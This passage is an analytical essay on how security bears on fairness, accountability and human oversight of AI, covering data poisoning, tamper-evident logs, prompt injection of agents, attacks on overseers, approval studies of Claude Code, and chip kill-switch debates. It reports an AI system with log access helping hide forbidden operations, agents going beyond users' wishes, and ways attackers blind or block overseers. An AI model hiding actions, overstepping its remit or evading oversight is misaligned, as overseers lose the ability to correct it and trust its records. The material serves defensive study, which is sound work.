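Security can prevent only the unfairness that someone causes by interfering with a system. There is good evidence that people could do this, but it comes from experiments, and an attacker would also need a motive. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone might bias loan decisions for profit, or make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit the agency.

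Bias can arise without an attacker. As Solans and colleagues point out, discrimination in machine learning often comes from training data that reflect past discrimination, and people who label photographs may make more mistakes with some skin colours than with others. The Florida records they used became well known because ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that software for predicting reoffending, as sold, was biased against Black people.

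Newer models also treat demographic groups differently without being attacked, though not in every test. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), 29 language models chose between job candidates with known qualifications. Overall, they favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant difference in hiring rates between demographic groups in its hiring task, though some of the internal signals that influenced the decisions did differ.

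Better protection against intruders would not have changed any of these results. In practice, making a system fair mostly involves checking the data, measuring errors for each group and correcting any problems found. An organisation that skips this work cannot make its model fair by buying more security.

The agencies' claim still holds in a limited form. Security matters more for keeping a system fair than for making it fair. Anyone who can alter the data, the model or the documents it reads can make a fair system unfair, possibly without affecting its accuracy. A fairness test is also good evidence only if the model that passed it is the one making decisions.

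Solans and colleagues mention that researchers have also used poisoning to make a model less unfair, by adding "antidote" records to its training data. The technique is much the same as the attack, differing in its aim and in whether the person had permission. A lender that uses antidotes therefore needs to log who added what, or an auditor may be unable to tell whether an added record was meant to repair the model or sabotage it.

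### Who changed the records?

Accountability means being able to determine what happened, who caused it, and who must answer for it. Suppose a regulator notices that the lender in the example refuses too many minority applicants, and the lender then finds the three altered repayments.

An investigator would start with the database log, which should show when each record changed. But the lender keeps the log on the same server as the records, and an administrator can edit both. Anyone who changed the repayments could also have deleted the log entries for those changes. If there are no entries, the investigator cannot tell whether somebody deleted them or the repayments were wrong from the beginning.

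If the log entries survive, they identify the account used as "loans-admin". Six employees and a contractor share its password, so the person responsible could be any of the seven or anyone they told. Because the log doesn't show which of them used the account, the innocent cannot clear themselves and a guilty person can blame the others.

Giving each person a separate login would help, but a login can be stolen. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a threat analysis whose contributors include staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, considers the theft of an overseer's login. The system would record everything the intruder did with it as the overseer's work, so even a complete and unaltered log would name the wrong person.

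AI agents add another uncertainty. Suppose the log names Maria, an employee who lets an agent tidy up the records using her login. The log doesn't distinguish her changes from the agent's. The lender could give the agent its own name, but unless the database checks that name, any program on the network can use it. Even if the right agent made the change, it may have been following an instruction hidden in a customer's letter.

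Ditz and colleagues also warn that an AI system with access to its own log files, or an overseer who has been bribed or threatened, could help an attacker hide forbidden operations. They analyze a general design, so they identify where the records can fail but not how often they do.

### Repairing the records

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry carries a fingerprint, a short number that a program computes from the text of the entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

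fingerprint of entry n = H(text of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a cryptographic hash function, whose output, or fingerprint, changes completely if even one character of the input changes. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored with it. If they replace that stored fingerprint too, entry 501's fingerprint no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

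An intruder who controls the server can change entries and recompute all the fingerprints to match. So the lender has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to somebody the intruder does not control, such as an outside auditor. If it does so every hour, the intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without creating a mismatch. The auditor does not need to see any customer's data, because the fingerprint does not reveal the entries.

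This protects the entries once the auditor has received the fingerprint covering them, but it doesn't ensure that they were true when the system wrote them. If an intruder logs in as Maria and changes the records, the log will keep a false entry under her name. An intruder can also switch the log off first, although a gap in the entries is itself a clue.

Verified delegation establishes who was acting for whom. Maria has her own login, and the agent has its own secret key. She issues a digitally signed statement that this agent may correct addresses in the loan file until Friday. The agent presents the statement with every request and uses its key to prove that it is the agent named in it. The database checks the statement and the proof, refuses any request other than an address correction, and records Maria's name and the agent's. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, it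 issues another statement with the same or narrower limits.

With this arrangement, the agent could not have altered the repayments. If Maria had given it permission to edit them, the investigator could at least have followed the signatures from the change back to her. The signatures would still not show whether a customer's letter had hijacked the agent, since a hijacked agent presents the same valid statement. To find that out, the investigator would need a record of what the agent read, which David C recommends keeping to detect attacks.

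A valid signature also proves only that somebody used the key. Lenders can reduce the risk of theft by keeping keys in devices that never reveal them, and Ditz and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise attempts to trick them out of their credentials. Some doubt remains, but an investigator can rely on a record protected in these ways much more than on an editable file and a shared password, because a forger would have had to steal the key, avoid setting off an alarm and match the fingerprint held externally.

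Accountability depends on security more than fairness does. Without some protection of the records, the first two parts of accountability become guesswork. Witnesses, paper files or a confession can provide other evidence, but an AI agent that makes thousands of changes a day will usually leave only digital traces.

### "We were hacked"

Good records can show that an intruder altered a lender's loan decisions, but not who must answer to the applicants who were refused. The lender may say that it was hacked and is a victim too.

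Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, discussed excuses of this kind in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), where she described four obstacles to accountability. Many people contribute to a system, so no one person seems to have caused the harm. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer. And companies claim ownership rights over software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

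A hacker's blame does not reduce the lender's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Blaming the hacker resembles blaming the computer, but it is more persuasive because the hacker did do something wrong. Similarly, a burglar is fully to blame for a burglary, but a bank that left the vault open is still at fault towards the customers whose money was inside.

Nissenbaum's point about bugs also applies to break-ins. A careless provider could excuse itself by citing the cyber agencies' view that incidents are inevitable, but that view is also a reason to limit the damage. Nissenbaum's remedy for bugs was an explicit standard of care, which makes it possible to distinguish faults that careful people missed from faults that nobody tried to prevent.

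An intrusion can shift the blame for the unfair loans only if it caused them. If the lender has a clean copy of the data from before the break-in, it can test this by retraining the model on that copy and measuring the gap again. In the example, the gap falls from 10.4 points to zero, so the intruder caused all of it. If it had fallen only to 8 points, the lender would still be accountable for those 8 points.

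Blame then depends on what the lender could reasonably have done. If the intruder used a flaw that nobody knew about, in software the lender kept up to date, and the lender also measured the gap every month, noticed the change and contacted the people it had refused, most of the blame belongs to the intruder. But if the intruder used the shared password, and nobody had changed it since the contractor left, the lender was already at fault before the intrusion.

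The cases of the Saudi petrochemical plant, whose safety controllers could be reprogrammed, and Mythos, involving a contractor's login, fall between these extremes. In both cases, the intruders' guilt does not explain why the systems were vulnerable.

Prompt injection is an especially weak excuse, given public warnings that it may never be fully fixed. A company that gives an agent control over its loan records and lets it read letters from strangers has accepted a known risk on behalf of its customers. The company can still say that the attacker was unusually clever, but it can't say that the attack was unforeseeable.

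The hardest case is a lender that cannot tell whether an intruder was involved because it kept no usable log. Giving it the benefit of the doubt would be a mistake, because companies could then avoid blame more easily by keeping bad records and not investigating. It makes more sense to treat the missing log as a failure in itself, and to accept hacking as an excuse only when the lender can produce evidence of a break-in.

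### Blaming the person at the screen

When a company cannot blame a hacker, it may blame the overseer who approved the decision, who is easy to single out because the log records a name next to each approval. But an approval is weak evidence of responsibility if the overseer had no real choice.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a lack of choice affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to watch over a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system greyed out those it had classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, this left six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject all the available actions, which they did less than 2 per cent of the time. In the last emergency, the drone crashed no matter what they chose.

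People with one available action felt less morally responsible than the other groups, and felt that they knew less and had less to do with causing the crash. Having two actions rather than six made no significant difference. The design that left overseers feeling least responsible also made the drone safest, because the AI system had removed every wrong answer and participants with one action therefore made better decisions in the first nine emergencies.

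The study measured feelings after a simulated crash, and most participants presumably had little experience with drones. Feeling less responsible also doesn't make someone less responsible, since a negligent overseer may feel no responsibility at all. The paper is inconsistent on whether participants held the AI system more responsible when they had less choice. Its abstract reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between participants who had one available action and those who had six.

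The experiment did not involve an attack, but an intruder could put an overseer in the same position by disabling controls. If the log recorded only the overseer's final click, the decision would look free when it was not. For the overseer to be judged fairly, the log also has to record which actions were available and what the screen showed at the time.

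## What does an overseer need, and how can an attacker take it away?

The participants in the drone experiment who had only one available action had the role of overseer but little power to oversee anything. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and look for the conditions under which a person can reliably do that.

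### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world".
- **Epistemic access:** she has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- **Self-control:** she "can decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and, once she has decided, follow through with it.
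- **Fitting intentions:** her intentions fit her role, or some other relevant standard.

How much causal power an overseer needs depends on her job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls. Someone overseeing an AI tool that assesses university applications might only need to be able to disregard a bad recommendation and report the problem to the provider. But her options must be real. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection form that nobody reads. Stopping a whole production line is expensive but still a real option.

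Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The overseer's knowledge can have gaps as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk.

Self-control can fail because of drink, lack of sleep or a seizure, or because the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. In that last case, whoever designed the job is at fault. A quick reflex still counts as self-control, for example when an overseer hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot would have injured someone.

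An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the power and knowledge he needs, but uses them to cause the harm he should prevent.

### Why these four?

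Suppose a driverless taxi is about to hit a cyclist, and a remote operator has a button to stop it. If her command doesn't reach the taxi, she can only watch. If her screen doesn't show the cyclist, she has no reason to act. If she has fallen asleep, she can't press the button, and if she wants the crash to happen, she won't. Each condition is therefore necessary. Sterz and colleagues consider the four conditions sufficient together because nothing prevents the operator from stopping the taxi if she knows about the danger, knows that the button will avert it, is able to press it and wants to.

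The argument depends partly on the word "sufficient" in the definitions. If knowledge is sufficient only when it is enough to reduce the risk, an overseer who fails for lack of knowledge never had sufficient knowledge, and no experiment could refute the claim. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how effective oversight must be for a given job. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying what an overseer lacks than for certifying that she has enough.

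They also describe a single overseer, but the work can be divided. In a control room, one technician might watch the readings while a colleague has the stop button. Neither would be effective alone, but they could be together if they can talk to each other. An attacker could then also target their communication.

The first three conditions are also what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, so they summarise their view in a formula:

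effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

A saboteur working as the overseer can be fully responsible for the resulting harm without being an effective overseer. If an overseer's stop button doesn't work, she is not responsible for failing to stop the system, even if her name is in the log, though she may be responsible for never testing the button.

### Oversight by an organisation

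*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns the conditions into questions that an organisation such as a hospital can answer. Does the overseer get the right information, can she pick out the signs of trouble in it, and does she interpret them correctly? Can she act, and is there an action that would work in the circumstances? The paper counts willingness as part of being able to act, so fitting intentions are no longer a separate condition.

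Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much less likely and less severe it makes harm. An organisation can at least try to measure this, whereas it can't read an overseer's intentions from a log. But the results can mislead when problems are rare. If an overseer's stop button has been broken for a year and nothing went wrong in that time, the overseer will still have a perfect record.

They also spread oversight across several layers. In their example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects a wrong report on one patient, developers watch for declining accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer can order the developers to retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on this framework for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed a risk that each of two overseers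 would leave a problem to the other. These exercises tested whether the template was usable but did not test whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

Another account of what people need comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but may have too little information and too few options to control the weapon.

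Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition is that the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition is that the outcome must always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Sterz and colleagues use "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms, and both groups draw on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. But the tracking condition describes how the system behaves, while the four conditions describe the person overseeing it. A weapon that holds its fire when civilians appear, as its commanders would want, can therefore meet the tracking condition when nobody is watching.

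An attack can break both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. A hijacked weapon responds to the attacker's reasons instead of its commanders'. Investigators may be able to trace the outcome to the attacker, but not to anyone in the chain of design and operation, unless someone in that chain carelessly left the weapon open to attack.

### Oversight as a target

Gaube and colleagues briefly mention that attackers can target oversight itself, and cite Ditz and colleagues, whose paper is about such attacks. The four conditions appear in both papers and in the one by Sterz and colleagues, but Langer and Baum worked on all three, so the repetition is not independent support for the conditions.

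Ditz and colleagues analysed oversight as if it were a computer application. They listed the parties, the data that passes between them, and what needs protection. The things to protect include passwords, user data and the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability, but also the four conditions.

Ditz and colleagues use the example of an eye clinic where an AI system examines scans of patients' retinas and suggests diagnoses and treatments. The six parties are the users, the AI system, the overseers, the software that helps them, their superiors, and an outside advisory body. The patients are users, and the doctors are both users and overseers. Five privilege boundaries run between these parties, marking where someone's permissions in the system change. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene as one of these permissions.

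| Boundary between | What crosses it | In the eye clinic | Who has more privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and AI system | Inputs and outputs | Scans and commands; images and results | The AI system |
| Users and overseers | Feedback and reports of problems | What patients tell the doctor | The overseers |
| AI system and overseers | Operating data one way, interventions the other | Suggested diagnoses; requests for other data | The overseers |
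| Overseers and superiors | Reports up, instructions down | Medical reports; work instructions | The superiors |
| Overseers and advisory body | Guidelines | Binding rules on diagnosis and treatment | The overseers |

The advisory body has no privileges in the AI system, but its guidelines are binding in the clinic. A forged guideline could change the decisions of every doctor there without anyone breaking into the system. Looking only at who has privileges can therefore miss people who can influence an overseer.

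The overseers' software is on their side of the boundary. It turns operating data into processed images, explanations and statistics. The diagram shows the data reaching the software through the overseers, to emphasise their importance, but Ditz and colleagues note that it could go straight from the AI system to the software without creating a new boundary. The direct route could make a large difference to the doctor, because if she sees the AI system only through the software, whoever controls the software can determine what she learns about the system.

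### Six kinds of threat

Ditz and colleagues looked for threats using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six types of attack. The examples in this table come from the eye clinic, and the last column lists the conditions that their general analysis links to each type.

| Threat | Example from the clinic | Condition at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A fake message from IT support gets a doctor to reveal her login | Self-control |
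| Tampering: altering the system or its data | A patient wears contact lenses that make the model misread the scan | Epistemic access |
| Repudiation: forbidden actions that are hard to trace | A patient interferes with the consulting-room computer | Any of the four, depending on the method |
| Information disclosure: reading restricted data | Someone left alone in the room copies patient data | None directly |
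| Denial of service: stopping people from using a system | Ransomware disables the clinic's network | Epistemic access, and causal power if the overseer works remotely |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining greater permissions | Malicious software on the scanner gives the AI system access to more stored files | Causal power |

The examples do not always fit the conditions well. For example, letting the AI system read more files does not stop a doctor from overruling it. An attacker who raises the system's privileges takes away her causal power only if the system can then overwrite her interventions. An AI system might also gain such privileges without an outside attacker.

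Spoofing is also an awkward fit. Ditz and colleagues argue that an overseer whose login is stolen no longer controls her own actions, because the system records the intruder's actions as hers. But she still has self-control as Sterz and colleagues define it, because she can decide what to do and do it. It seems more accurate to say that somebody with causal power and bad intentions has joined the oversight, and that the system cannot tell that person from her. This matters for the remedy, since rest or better working hours would not help.

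Information disclosure doesn't directly take away any of the conditions, but it can help an intruder plan an attack that does. For example, an intruder who knows which scans the doctors check carefully could target the others.

Ditz and colleagues' analysis is conceptual, so they did not attack a real clinic, count past incidents or estimate how often any of these attacks would work. They recommend that anyone applying the method assess how easy each threat is to carry out and how much damage it could do. A clinic can therefore use the table as a good list of things to check, but can't use it to decide whether to worry more about contact lenses or fake e-mails.

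### Bribes and threats

An attacker can also target the overseer rather than the computers. Ditz and colleagues treat bribery as an attack on fitting intentions, because the overseer now acts for the money, and coercion as an attack on self-control, because someone else determines what she does. An attacker can use either to get confidential data from her.

A bribed doctor and a threatened one can look the same from the outside, since both may approve a diagnosis they know is wrong. Under the formula, the bribed doctor is fully responsible because she has causal power, knowledge and self-control. A doctor acting under a threat to her child may not be responsible at all. Many cases will fall in between, because a person under a mild threat can still refuse.

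Coercion and bribery also call for different safeguards. A coerced overseer usually still wants to prevent the harm, so she will report the threat if she can do so safely. Ditz and colleagues recommend secure whistleblowing channels and a clear procedure for reporting threats. A bribed overseer won't report herself. Against bribery, they recommend training, rules on conflicts of interest and mandatory disclosure, but someone who has already taken the money can lie on the disclosure form. Having a second person independently check some of her decisions would give better protection, though an attacker with enough money could bribe them both.

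### When the stop command goes nowhere

An invented example shows how much each part of oversight matters. An overseer sees 90 per cent of an AI system's harmful outputs. She judges 90 per cent of those correctly and tries to stop them, and her interventions work 99 per cent of the time. The share of harmful outputs she stops is:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80

Out of 1,000 harmful outputs, she sees 900, recognises 810 and stops about 802. (Each rate applies only to the outputs that passed the step before, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent.)

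Now an attacker blocks her commands on their way to the AI system. The last number becomes zero, and so does the result:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0 = 0

The overseer still sees 900 harmful outputs, recognises 810 and presses the button 810 times, but this no longer prevents any harm. Her screen looks normal because the attacker has not touched the data coming to her. If the screen confirms only that she sent a command, not that the system carried it out, she will think she is preventing about as much harm as before. The attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant allegedly wanted much the same effect.

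A more careful attacker would leave most of the oversight working. Suppose he needs only ten of the 1,000 harmful outputs to get through, and hides those ten from the overseer. She still stops about 794 of the other 990, so her overall rate falls from 80.2 to 79.4 per cent, a change nobody would notice. But the chance of each hidden output getting through has risen from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent. A high average rate is therefore weak evidence that an overseer would stop an attack.

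The example leaves out harmless outputs that the overseer stops by mistake. If she stopped every output without looking at it, she would prevent 99 per cent of the harm, but the system would be useless.

### Oversight that fails without an attacker

The starting figure of 80 per cent may be optimistic even for a system that nobody attacks. If the overseer has so many cases that she sees only 40 per cent of the harmful outputs, or trusts the system so much that she recognises only half of those she sees, the result is much worse:

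| Invented case | Seen | Judged correctly | Interventions that work | Harmful outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 90% | 99% | 80% |
| Too many cases | 40% | 90% | 99% | 36% |
| Too much trust | 90% | 50% | 99% | 45% |
| Both problems | 40% | 50% | 99% | 20% |
| Blocked commands | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is especially likely when the system is reliable, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the overseer may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Improving a system can therefore make its overseer worse at catching the failures that remain. It can also help an attacker, who may be counting on the overseer to approve one bad output after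 thousands of good ones.

Overload is the other common problem. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has pointed out that overseers have many cases and tight schedules (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025). In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an attacker who knows which answers the overseers skip could hide a false grade among them.

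Some remedies for overreliance on a system make the overseer's overload worse. According to research cited by Sterz and colleagues, people seem to be less influenced by a system's answer if they have to think about the case themselves first. But this takes time, which an overloaded overseer doesn't have, and people like the system less when it requires this of them.

Badly chosen incentives can also make the conditions fail. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report every time she overrides the system may leave bad outputs alone to avoid explaining herself. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the system's outputs quickly. In the eye clinic, a doctor who checks the AI system carefully might reveal her own mistake, since she also used it to make the diagnosis.

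Over time, overseers may lose the skills they need. A doctor who rarely reads a scan without AI help gets less practice at noticing when the AI is wrong. Gaube and colleagues call this a dilemma, because using an AI system can weaken the expertise needed to oversee it.

Green takes this kind of criticism furthest. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight and, as Sterz and colleagues report, found little evidence that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either does alone. Sterz and colleagues agree that the results are mixed, but point to cases in which people caught a system's errors. They also cite a method in which the system proposes a set of likely answers and a person chooses from the set when it contains more than one. This made the combined decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

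Security is therefore only part of what effective oversight needs. Protecting the overseer's login and commands would not help the tired doctor or the one with 15 seconds per case. It would prevent the problem in the last row of the table, but not those in the three rows above it.

### Attacks that an overseer notices

An attack does much less damage if the overseer notices it. Suppose the AI system in the example produces 100 harmful outputs a day for 30 days. When oversight works normally, about 594 of the 3,000 get through. If an attacker blocks the overseer's commands for the whole month and nobody notices, all 3,000 get through. If the overseer notices after one day and switches to an equally good backup, about 674 get through, so the attack adds about 80 harmful outputs instead of about 2,400.

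Ditz and colleagues propose six general countermeasures, some to detect attacks and others to prevent them:

- **Intrusion detection** records activity on the network and its computers and looks for signs of a break-in.
- **Encryption** stops outsiders from reading or altering data on its way to and from the overseer.
- **Network management** filters hostile traffic, so that a flood of requests is less likely to cut her off.
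- **Transparency** about a system's components and training data makes attacks easier to spot.
- **Training** prepares overseers for attempts to trick, bribe or threaten them.
- **Red teaming** means asking an independent group to attack the system and report what they find.

For the eye clinic, they add a list of devices approved to connect to the equipment and an instruction never to leave patients alone with it. They also call for several layers of oversight, so that people other than the doctors also check the doctors' work. They describe the general list as a minimum and say researchers still need to find out how well such measures protect oversight.

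None of the six confirms that a stop command has worked. An overseer can test this by occasionally stopping a harmless output and checking, without relying on her own screen, whether the system really stopped. She would also benefit from a second way to intervene that doesn't use the same network, such as a switch that cuts the power. The switch would still work if an attacker controlled the ordinary stop button, so she would keep her causal power. A power switch is more suitable for a retinal scanner than for a machine that is keeping someone alive.

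Everyone in the clinic notices a ransomware attack. The scanner can work without the network, so Ditz and colleagues say that emergency examinations could continue, but without effective oversight. The doctor would lose much of her epistemic access to the AI system, but she would at least know that her usual checks were missing. She could then postpone patients who can wait, ask a colleague for a second opinion, or treat the AI system's suggestion as only a guess.

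If somebody has poisoned the model, the doctor may see nothing unusual on her screen, so she has to rely on other evidence. For example, a patient may complain of failing sight after the system has classified his eyes as healthy. Ditz and colleagues consider the consultation an important signal for oversight, and an attacker who controls only the computers cannot change what the patient tells her. Developers who compare results over many patients might also notice a pattern that no single doctor could see. But if the doctor and the developers depend on the same altered data, they can all be wrong.

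## Does human oversight add security or create new weak points?

A person who has to approve an AI agent's risky actions can stop a hijacked agent before it does harm. This matters because prompt injection may never be fully fixed. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 an automatic check replaced this default on several plans, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

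Human approval protects a system only if the person sees the true request and their answer arrives unaltered. An attacker may falsify the request so that the person approves one action and the agent carries out another. The argument for approval can therefore become circular, because the check meant to secure the system works only if the system is already secure.

### How carefully do people approve?

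Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design.

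Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89 per cent).

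The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although they also knew that someone was evaluating them. The company also has an interest in the result, since it sells the tool and wants people to leave it running for longer. It is harder to dismiss the fall in refusals during a session, from about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Low stakes can't explain that decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start. But the people who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

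In this experiment, the human testers would have added very little protection to the automatic check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

A careful user still has an advantage over the automatic check because she knows what she wanted. Anthropic ran the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond an employee's wishes, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic concedes that the check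 is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

Many users let Claude Code run commands without approving each one. In June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of those rules let practically any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

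Experienced users may oversee the agent by interrupting it rather than approving each action. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users who have had 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. That is reasonable, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users would catch an attack. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent).

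Asking less often might keep people more alert. Only 0.8 per cent of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would need about eight approvals for every 1,000 actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who does roughly this, leaving all his own coding to the automatic check but reviewing the agent's work himself when it affects other teams. However, the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, before they had much time to get bored, so asking fewer questions would help only if people also took longer over each one.

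### What a thief gains from the power to intervene

An overseer has to be able to stop, correct or inspect the AI system, and anyone who steals the overseer's access can do the same. Ditz and colleagues therefore argue that human oversight creates a new attack surface. For example, adding a remote stop button gives an intruder a way to shut the system down.

The most thorough case against building in such access comes from a dispute about encrypted messages. In 2015 the head of the FBI and the British prime minister wanted the authorities to be able to read them with a warrant. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts replied. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, made three general objections:

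- Companies had begun to delete encryption keys immediately after use, so that a thief who stole a key could not read old messages. Access for the authorities would force them to keep a means of reading those messages.
- The extra features would make software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. The police would normally use the features in secret, which would make them harder to test.
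- The keys would attract attackers, because anyone who stole them could read whatever the police could read. Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them between several people, but the police wanted access too quickly for that.

Past wiretapping cases show that attackers use built-in access when they can get it. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful wiretapping feature in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to tap the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. When the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, tested switches built to allow government wiretaps, it found security problems in every one submitted. Nobody knows what share of such systems attackers have abused, because an unknown number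 of cases went unnoticed.

### Remote shut-off in AI chips

The same argument came up again in 2025 over the chips that run AI models. American lawmakers wanted to stop people smuggling advanced Nvidia chips into China. China's cyber regulator then summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely.

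Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips have any of these. It argues that a shut-off wired into the hardware would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. The company compares a built-in shut-off to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

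The company also has a commercial reason to object, since distrust among foreign customers could cost it sales, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. Much of the argument was about switching chips off, which the main bill, the Chip Security Act, did not require. The bill concerns where chips are. One way to check a chip's location is to time messages between it and a server in a known place. A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Someone who broke into such a system might learn or fake the chips' locations, but that alone would not let them switch the chips off.

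The bill's supporters, in turn, slightly overstate how firmly it rules out kill switches. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill must not be read as requiring one. According to Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would also have the government assess whether more mechanisms are needed, possibly including a kill switch.

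By November 2026 the Senate had put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering location trackers in early December. Nvidia had meanwhile introduced a requirement for some overseas data centres to run a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

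Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). This could create a real shut-off, because whoever controlled the licences could stop a chip by withholding its licence.

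### Does the same case apply to an operator's own stop button?

Suppose a hospital can remotely stop an AI system that it runs itself. Most of the objections to police access and to chip shut-off are weaker here:

| | Police access to messages | Remote shut-off in chips | Hospital's stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | Police, provider or a third party | Government or manufacturer | The hospital |
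| What a thief could do | Read messages, and perhaps forge them | Stop computers | Stop one system |
| Reach of one key | Potentially every user | Potentially every chip with the feature | One system |
| Testing | Hard, because use is secret | Depends on the design | Easy; staff can practise |

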